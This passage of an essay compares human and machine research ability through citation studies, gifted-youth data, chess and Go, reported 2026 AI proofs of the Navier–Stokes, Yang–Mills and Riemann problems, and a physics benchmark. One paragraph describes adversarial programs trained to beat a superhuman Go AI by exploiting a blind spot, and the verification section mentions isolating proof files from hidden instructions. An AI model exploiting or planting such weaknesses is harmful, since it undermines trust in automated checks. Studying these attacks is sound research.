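Luck nevertheless has much more influence on any single paper. The variance of log p is 0.93 and that of log Q is 0.21, so differences between physicists account for only about 18% of the variation in how often others cite a paper. The variance of log Q also gives the value of one more standard deviation, which the sampling argument lacked. One standard deviation among successful physicists, rather than the whole population, is the square root of 0.21, or 0.46, and multiplies citations per paper by e^0.46, or about 1.6. A one-in-a-thousand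 physicist, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, would get about 4 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. Total citations also depend on how many papers a person writes, and the same physicist would have about 14 times the median total.

These leads are far smaller than Shockley's factor of fifty, but they would still give a superhuman researcher a large advantage. If the pattern for Q held up to about 9.3 standard deviations, the level of the AI Futures Project's superintelligent researcher, that researcher would get about 17 times as many citations per paper as the one-in-a-thousand physicist. Nobody knows whether it does, because the sample contains no one close to that level.

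Citation counts can exaggerate the spread. Famous authors get more citations for the same work, and a physicist in a crowded field has more colleagues to cite it. Both effects could last a whole career and look like a high Q. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where Q comes from, and that their mathematics would be the same if it reflected something other than ability. Their sample also leaves out people who gave up physics early. But citations can also understate the greatest work. Physicists use general relativity every day without citing Einstein's papers of 1915, which in any case appeared in German and not in the *Physical Review*.

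Lev Landau, the Soviet theorist who won the Nobel Prize in 1962, thought the gaps were much larger. He kept a private ranking of physicists on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 5, on which each additional point meant a tenfold smaller contribution. According to his colleagues, he put Newton at 0, Einstein at 0.5, and the founders of quantum mechanics, such as Bohr, Heisenberg and Dirac, at 1. He placed himself at 2.5 and later moved himself up to 2. That would mean Einstein contributed about 30 times as much as Landau, and about 30,000 times as much as a physicist at 5. The ranking is an insider's judgement, and Landau left no method that anyone could check. Still, he knew the subject as well as anyone, and he did not think the best physicists were nearly equal, since he rated even Einstein's contribution at about a third of Newton's.

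### Does more ability keep helping?

Scientists' output could vary widely even if intelligence stopped mattering above some level, because they would still differ in luck, effort and character. Psychology's threshold hypothesis puts that level at an IQ of about 120. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, describes the idea as well loved but apparently false. If it were true, there would be less reason to expect a more intelligent machine to do better physics.

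The best test comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed more than 5,000 gifted children into adulthood. The children took the SAT before they turned 13. The exam is meant for students about four years older, so it is hard enough at that age to separate the able from the exceptional. Ability varies widely even within the top 1%, which includes IQs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range.

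The study divided 2,385 of these participants, all in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, into quarters by their score, and compared what they had achieved at least 25 years later. If a ceiling lay below this group, the quarters should have done about equally well. Instead the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter on every measure:

| Achievement | Odds in the top quarter as a multiple of the bottom quarter's |
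|---|---|
| Doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 18.2 |
| Tenure in one of those fields at a top-50 university | 7.7 |
| At least one patent | 6.1 |
| At least one publication in those fields | 5.9 |
| Income in the top 5% | 3.3 |

The odds of an achievement are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. For rare achievements, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of shares, but for common ones the ratio of odds makes the difference look larger. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, an article on this research, concludes that ability does not stop mattering beyond a threshold.

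High scores could also help indirectly by getting children into better universities. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* addresses part of this objection by comparing people with the same level of degree. Among its 1,586 participants, those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. The comparison doesn't rule out the effects of differences between universities or of the encouragement a child gets after an exceptional score.

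The pattern continues among the top one in 10,000. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By their mid-thirties, about 52% had a doctorate, compared with roughly a quarter of the participants from the top 1% and about 1% of the general population. At least one patent was held by 14.5%, compared with about 1% of American adults. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) examined another 259 equally gifted children identified by Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents, lower than in the first group but still far above average.

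Exceptional ability is not enough for a scientific career, though. Lubinski and colleagues also followed 586 students from leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. Ten years later, about 27% of these students had patents, a higher share than in the top 0.01% group, probably because they had already chosen careers in which people invent things. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* reports that, forty years on, only 4.1% of the participants in two of the study's cohorts had tenure at a major research university, another 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These figures come from the paper's abstract, as quoted by a former participant on his blog in 2015.

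These results are strong evidence against a ceiling near an IQ of 120, and fairly strong evidence against one within the top 1%. They are much weaker evidence about Einstein's level. One in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the study measures success by things that thousands of people achieve every year. A doctorate also doesn't distinguish Einstein from a competent physicist, since both earned one.

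### The time it takes to learn

Time is one factor in research that certainly has a limit for humans. The men in Lubinski and colleagues' graduate sample worked 51 hours a week on average. A week has 168 hours, so even someone who never slept could work only about 3.3 times as long.

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation of researchers must either study for longer or learn a narrower part of the subject. Those who specialize then need collaborators who know the rest. American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century fit this account. Inventors' average age at their first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, teams grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields.

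Jones found a similar delay among Nobel laureates and famous inventors. They began to produce major ideas at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century, and at about 31 by its end. They didn't make up for the late start by achieving more in later life.

This limit applies to people, not to physics. A human student has to learn quantum field theory from the beginning even if a million others already know it, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI model with everything it has learned. If Jones is right, the human disadvantage also grows as physics advances, because people have to learn more to reach the frontier while their lifetimes don't get longer. A single person might still have great insights, but would know a shrinking share of the potentially relevant knowledge. The burden of learning can also partly explain why adding researchers brings falling returns.

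But advances in physics can also reduce how much newcomers need to learn. Students now learn Maxwell's equations in a few months, without repeating the decades of experiments and false starts that led to them. New theories can make old expertise less useful, too. Heisenberg and Dirac were both 23 when they did their first great work on quantum mechanics in 1925, when mastery of the older theory was of limited help. Jones and Bruce Weinberg later found that physicists did their prize-winning work at younger ages around that time, before the age rose again.

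*Productivity of a Scientist*, which analyzes over 53 million authors and close to 90 million papers, finds that the number of papers individual scientists publish has stayed quite stable over the past century. This is weaker evidence against Jones than it seems, because teams have grown and a paper by five people counts as a publication for each of them. Longer training may also have other causes, such as universities demanding more qualifications for the same jobs.

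### Why athletics looks different

In athletics, the best performers do seem to bunch below a limit. Statisticians estimate that limit with extreme-value theory, which uses only the best results and asks how quickly they thin out. Among performances above some high threshold, the share that beat it by more than y is roughly

(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale and γ the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, the share falls to zero at y = σ/|γ|, and no better performance is possible. For instance, if sprinters' speeds had σ = 0.1 metres per second and γ = −0.2, nobody could beat the threshold by more than 0.5 metres per second. If γ is zero or positive, there is no limit. A log-normal distribution has γ = 0, so anyone who fits a log-normal curve to scientific output has already assumed that the output has no maximum.

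John Einmahl and Sander Smeets used this method in 2011 to estimate the fastest possible time for the men's 100 metres, given the conditions of the day. Their answer was 9.51 seconds, less than 1% faster than the 9.58 that Usain Bolt had run in 2009. If scientific ability were like sprinting, Einstein might have been within a few per cent of the best physicist possible.

Estimates of this kind can fail quickly, however. In 2008 Einmahl and Jan Magnus put the limit for the men's marathon at 2 hours, 4 minutes and 6 seconds. Haile Gebrselassie ran 7 seconds faster that year, and in 2023 Kelvin Kiptum ran the distance in 2:00:35. The method assumes that future runners will resemble past ones and race in similar conditions, but running shoes have improved a great deal since 2008. Physicists' tools change even more, and there is no measure of insight comparable to race times from which to estimate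 γ.

Sprinting also depends on one body repeating the same movement, so muscle strength and nerve speed limit all sprinters in much the same way. If Shockley was right, research combines several abilities that few people have together, which leaves room for better combinations even where each ability is near its limit. A machine that does physics doesn't have to share the limits of a human brain, just as a motorcycle can cover 100 metres in half Bolt's time because it doesn't use legs.

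The lack of bunching among scientists doesn't show how far the best of them could be surpassed, though. If the best possible physicist could produce only twice as much as Einstein, the spread of output in Shockley's laboratories and the *Physical Review* would be the same, because almost everyone in them was far below that level. Sotala discusses one reason why such a limit might exist. Small errors in our knowledge of the world can grow so fast that predicting each step further into the future takes many times as much data, as in weather forecasting. If an error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but argues that they give no reason to think humans are close to them.

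## Games and mathematics, where machines have overtaken or challenged the best humans

Machines have surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, where every game ends in a score. In 2026 they also began to solve famous problems in mathematics, the skill closest to theoretical physics.

### Chess, and how to read a rating

Chess ratings use a formula by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts player A's average score against player B, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

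expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A is rated 400 points higher, the power of ten is 10^−1, and A should score 1/1.1, or about 0.91, per game. With an 800-point lead, A should score 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating so far, 2,882, in May 2014. The program Stockfish is rated a little above 3,600 on CCRL, a list on which volunteers rate chess programs by playing them against one another. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because Carlsen earned his against people and there have been too few games between champions and programs to put the ratings on one scale. If they were comparable, the gap of roughly 750 points would mean that Carlsen at his best would score one or two points in 100 games against Stockfish. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match 4–2 to the program Deep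 Fritz in 2006, and programs have improved a great deal since.

Chess also limits how large a lead can become, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. Suppose a player draws one game in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the other nine. The player's average score is 0.05, which the formula converts into a lead of about 510 points for the opponent, and that lead could not grow any larger.

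Draughts leaves even less room for a flawless machine to surpass the best human player, Marion Tinsley. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play ends in a draw, and Tinsley lost fewer than ten competitive games between 1950 and his death in 1995. When he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, 33 of their 39 games were draws.

### Go without human teachers

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, after training partly on games by strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the method. For each position, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible move and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search uses those estimates to explore 1,600 lines of play, and it usually finds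 a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. In a 1,000-game match, it then beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six and drew the rest. Because most games were drawn, its average score was only 0.57, equivalent to a lead of about 52 rating points.

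AI Impacts has also estimated that programs took about 49 years in chess, and more than 30 in Go, to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the champions. These estimates count against inferring from Yudkowsky's diagram, which places all humans close together on a long line, that machines will pass through the human range almost at once. AlphaGo Zero passed through it in less than three days, but only after researchers had spent decades finding the method and waiting for faster computers. In physics, machines could pass through the human range quickly if today's methods are already good enough, or take decades if they are not.

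Professional Go players also made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, comparing the estimated chance of winning after each move with the estimate after the program's own choice. Once superhuman programs had arrived, professionals played more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves were more often good than before.

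The grader is a program, so the measure favours players who copy programs' habits. But those habits win games, so most of the improvement is probably real. If so, the best players before 2016 had not reached the limit of the human brain, since people with the same kind of brain played better after learning from programs. Professionals had studied Go full time for centuries without finding these moves, and physicists have worked on quantum theory for only one century, with far slower feedback.

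A program that plays better than the best humans can still have serious weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to ordinary amateurs. Its main tactic is to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring, a threat that KataGo fails to detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The same group later tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. A machine physicist with a similar weakness could be better than Einstein on most problems and still make a mistake that a student would catch.

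### What Lean can check

In mathematics, where there is no opponent to beat, a proof traditionally counted as correct once other mathematicians had read it and found no gap. But AI systems now write proofs too long for anyone to read, so most of the evidence about the results of 2026 depends on Lean, a language for formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

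A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from a few logical axioms. The kernel could contain a bug, so programmers have written several kernels in different languages. A bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel follows fixed rules, unlike the statistical models that write the proofs, so being persuasive doesn't help a false argument pass.

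No kernel can tell whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one that mathematicians care about. People have to read that part. For the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory until November 2026, it is short. The Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, contains a statement of the hypothesis: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The exclusion of 1 is there because Lean has to give the function some value at that point, where the real one is infinite. Details like this are easy to get wrong. A commenter on Computational Complexity points out that bad Python code may merely have tolerable bugs, whereas one incorrect definition in Lean can make a whole proof worthless.

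AI systems have also made formalising proofs in Lean much less work. It used to take teams of volunteers, but by September 2026 researchers could have an AI model write the code. Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to Computational Complexity this "hardly caused a stir".

### Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents and a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

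∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate a swirl into a smaller and faster one, while the viscosity term smooths it out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars, one of its seven Millennium Prizes, to anyone who could determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth.

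On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal model had constructed a fluid flow that starts at rest, is driven by a smooth force and always has finite energy, but whose speed grows without bound in a finite time. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. Near its centre, acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

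Proving any one of four statements would solve Clay's official problem. Under statements A and B, flows without an outside force always stay smooth. Under C and D, some flow with a smooth outside force breaks down. The first statement in each pair covers infinite space, and the second covers space that repeats. OpenAI claimed C and D. Both can be true even if A and B are true, so the result left open whether flows without an outside force always stay smooth.

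According to OpenAI, its researchers did much to guide the agents but did none of the proof themselves. After hearing on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, they set agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents then solved an easier problem in about 50 hours by finding a flow that breaks down without any outside force under the Euler equations, which omit viscosity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

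The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 11 human careers of 80,000 hours each. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Guardian later put it at $15 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

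Mathematicians mostly accept that the result is true, but have disputed its proof and how much people can learn from it. In a study published on 6 October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean code would verify the theorem but not the 166-page paper that people are trying to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said in September that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

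The origin of the result matters more for the comparison with humans. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. They announced on the same day that they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force, and had also used AI models. Their progress was the source of the rumour. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken the route he and Alpöge were already following with Codex and Claude, Anthropic's model. OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

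Even by OpenAI's account, the agents benefited from human progress, because the company learned that somebody was close to a solution before it spent the money. Martin Hairer of EPFL, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. So 88 hours is an impressive time for finishing a solution that humans had already partly worked out. We can infer little from that about how long the best human would have needed to finish it, which might have been a year or ten.

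On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Yang–Mills: a shortage of Balabans

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions agree with experiment to great accuracy. But nobody had shown that its quantum version exists as an exact mathematical object in four-dimensional space-time. Physicists usually replace space-time with a lattice of separate points, on which every quantity is finite, and then shrink the spacing toward zero. Mathematicians want proof that this process leads to a definite theory. Solving the Millennium problem also requires proving that there is a mass gap, which means that every particle in the theory has at least some fixed positive mass.

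OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved existence but not the mass gap. The model had produced a written proof by 9 September, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October, according to a company timetable quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists under the Nobel laureate David Gross, who kept it private while they checked it. On 10 November they reported that the theorem in the roughly million-line Lean code was the right one. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released the material later that month.

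Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem does not meet the prize's definition of existence. He cites the official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes existence by compactness alone, and says OpenAI proved existence only in this sense, without the extra properties the problem requires. A compactness argument shows that some selection of ever finer lattices converges to a limit. That limit need not be unique, just as some terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … can be selected to converge to 0 and others to 1. It also need not behave like the theory physicists use. Jaffe was one of Gross's five, so the committee can hardly have overlooked the clause, but its check that the code matches OpenAI's claim does not settle whether the claim meets the prize's requirements.

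OpenAI also announced proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and for what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. These look weaker. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessments of them as highly incomplete. He objects that the supposed completion contains no Higgs field and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model.

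Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but did not expect it to change how physicists work. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers pursued in the 1980s. Witten said the proof had taken so long because the programme, though it had no obvious obstacles, was very complicated. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model supplied a lot of expert labour rather than an idea beyond human reach. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap, for which nobody has done the equivalent groundwork, is "pretty far off".

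Other physicists were less impressed, including Andreas Karch of the University of Texas. He said that the result only tidied things up for people who want mathematical cleanliness and that no physicist cared, according to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics. His assessment is harsh, but the theory's predictions were already accurate to many decimal places before anyone proved that it existed.

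### Hundreds of papers, and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The company has since retracted several manuscripts because of mistakes, according to an essay in Nautilus. The essay doesn't say how many, so it is impossible to calculate an error rate or tell whether most of the faulty papers lacked Lean proofs, as one would expect. The essayist, a mathematician for 45 years, thinks that people cannot understand most of the remaining manuscripts, but that some would merit a Fields Medal if correct.

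OpenAI's results that day included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Under this hypothesis, the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part of s is 1. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the full Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula estimates the number of primes below x with an error smaller than (√x · ln x) / (8π), except when x is small. There are about 37.6 billion primes below 10^12, and the error would be less than 1.1 million, or about three parts in 100,000. A zero with a real part closer to 1 would allow larger errors.

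Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, by the Guardian's account in Business Today. He also claimed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which says the same about the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19. (These all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.)

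According to a note on Alpöge's website, he chose to combine two very different ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he identified the real situation that resembled that setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him.

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has an m-fold zero at each of N points, N is at most d/m. A polynomial of degree 1,000, for example, can have tenfold zeros at no more than 100 points. The method uses derivatives to ensure that the zeros repeat, because a zero is repeated wherever the derivative is zero too. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain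 of theta lifts, which are transformations between families of highly symmetrical functions. Each link in the chain partly fills the role of a repeated zero. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, or about 1,000 links when X is a million.

Alpöge writes that this was one of "tens" of such contributions. In a footnote, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his description of them may make no sense. His account of who did what is therefore first-hand but incomplete, and he works for Claude's maker, which had listed its shares the day before.

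### What the checks cover

The proof itself does not depend on anybody's account. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules, and the checks came quickly:

| Date (2026) | What was established |
|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the code, without a readable proof. |
| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis. |
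| 22 November | Several independent checkers have accepted the full proof, but a run of the full export through Lean's own kernel is unfinished. Clay lists the problem as unsolved. |
| 29 November | A newspaper reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. |
| Early December | Clay has not decided whether to award the prize. |

*Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes the joint statement of 21 November, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy so that hidden instructions in the original files could not interfere. Two of the programs they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Two other tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to the one already in Mathlib, so nobody had swapped in an easier problem.

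Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the work. He confirmed that every module passed and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function but not the wider classes of similar functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) mentions an unfinished run, but that run concerned the complete exported proof in one piece, so it is compatible with his report that each module had passed. Sutherland also told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he knew of at least three other mathematicians who had verified the proof on their own systems.

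An error is now very unlikely, because several separately written programs would all have to miss it. Datta (2026) reports the shorter version in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* but does not name the team. If the figure is right, more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary, and people may be able to study the argument much sooner than its original length suggested. The widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke for which Alpöge later apologised, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

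Clay awards the prize only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI. Maynard said he was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it.

### How large is the lead in mathematics?

No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that humans and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. As late as August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function's zeros. Measured by the share of famous problems solved, the year's results put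 mathematicians working with AI well beyond the human peak.

It is less clear whether AI alone has passed the human peak. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who had planned since his student days to work on this problem, and he chose the ideas that led to the proof. Nobody has shown that Claude, or another mathematician using Claude, would have found those ideas without him. Navier–Stokes is better evidence for machines working alone, because OpenAI's staff steered the agents mainly by choosing targets and sharing the agents' own results. However, it was also the problem humans were closest to solving.

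A human might also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. The draft has gaps, and mathematicians are still reading it. If they can repair it, the machine will have been ahead mostly in time, but if they can't, the case that it was ahead in ideas becomes somewhat stronger.

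Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's description suggests a new connection, but only people who understand the argument will be able to judge how deep that connection is. For now, a blind comparison of papers would favour humans, because referees could not follow most of what the machines write.

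### A clear test and cheap practice

In chess, Go and formal mathematics, success has a clear test, either a won game or a proof that a proof checker such as Lean accepts, and a machine can easily make millions of attempts. In interviews that 虎嗅网 retells, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says AI succeeded first in mathematics and programming because both have a self-contained way of checking answers, which AI training depends on. Mathematics lacks Go's endless supply of evenly matched opponents, but a program can generate new problems and Lean can check the attempted proofs.

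Physics has these conditions at some stages of research and lacks them at others:

| Stage | Clear test of success? | Cheap, repeated practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a theory | Partly: it must reproduce what existing theories get right | Yes for old results, no for new predictions |
| Choosing a question | No, or only years later | No |
| Turning it into a calculation | Partly: known special cases expose many mistakes | Yes |
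| Calculating | Yes, when the problem is verifiable | Yes |
| Testing against the world | Yes, if an experiment is possible | Rarely |

Calculation is the stage most like the games, and recent physics benchmarks support this. Proofs in mathematical physics, such as the one for Yang–Mills, belong in the same category. Building a theory is harder to classify. A machine could practise by trying to rediscover general relativity from what physicists knew in 1910, for example, but keeping every trace of the answer out of its training would be difficult. For new theories there may be no test, as in quantum gravity, where no experiment can yet distinguish between proposals.

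Choosing a research question is hard to practise and has no clear test of success, and a machine's lead in mathematics would be least likely to carry over to this part of physics. Even in mathematics, people still did much of the choosing in 2026. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, Clay's committee picked the Millennium problems in 2000, and somebody had to point OpenAI's agents at Navier–Stokes.

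## Calculation in theoretical physics

By late 2026, machines had roughly reached the human peak in calculation, the stage of physics research most like chess and Go. It is harder to tell how far they have passed that peak, mainly because human experts write the answer keys for the tests.

### Fifty unpublished problems

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems in their fields whose answers were easy to check but impossible to guess or look up. They collected 50, on subjects from black holes to viruses that infect bacteria. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer.

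A few contributors took problems from their private research notes. More often, contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the published answer was no help. Supervisors often set this kind of exercise for new graduate students, and researchers sometimes turn one into a minor paper.

The test had two tracks. Agents could search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" one. They could write and run programs on both, using a virtual machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory.

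| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

(The GLM cost is at list prices. The team actually paid a flat $180 for both tracks.)

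Web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. A human would need to look up a particular paper to understand the notation in one problem. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Without search, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible.

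### A black string between two walls

One of the problems is to find the "Page time" of a black string. A black hole slowly gives off radiation. The entropy of that radiation measures how strongly the radiation is linked to what remains inside, and it rises at first. If black holes don't destroy information, the entropy has to stop rising eventually. The moment it stops is called the Page time, after the physicist Don Page.

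The problem is set in a simplified universe, a four-dimensional space-time with negative curvature. A black string, which is a black hole stretched out along one direction, runs between two walls called branes, each tilted 18 degrees from the vertical. In such a universe, physicists can calculate entropy from an area:

S = A / (4G)

Here A is the area of the smallest surface that meets certain conditions, and G is Newton's constant. There are two candidates for this surface. One runs from the edge where the branes meet to one of the branes, and its area stays constant. The other passes through the black string's horizon to a matching edge on the far side, and its area keeps growing because the space behind the horizon stretches. The growing surface starts out smaller, so the entropy grows with it. The two areas become equal at the Page time. After that, the constant surface is the smaller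 one, so the entropy stops growing.

The problem is stated in two sentences of jargon, without any of this explanation. A solver has to recognise the setting, find a paper that treats the five-dimensional version, and rewrite its equations for four dimensions. No ordinary formula solves the new equations, and they break down at the end points, so the solver has to approximate them with a series there. The solver then uses a numerical method called shooting, which involves guessing a starting slope, following the curve to the other end, measuring how far it misses, and correcting the guess.

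Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper and helped coordinate the test, needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a few other experts had both the physics and numerical skills to do it, and that they would have needed several days.

Astra and Opus solved the problem with search. Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a published paper instead of using the different values the problem specified.

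### One failure, and several false alarms

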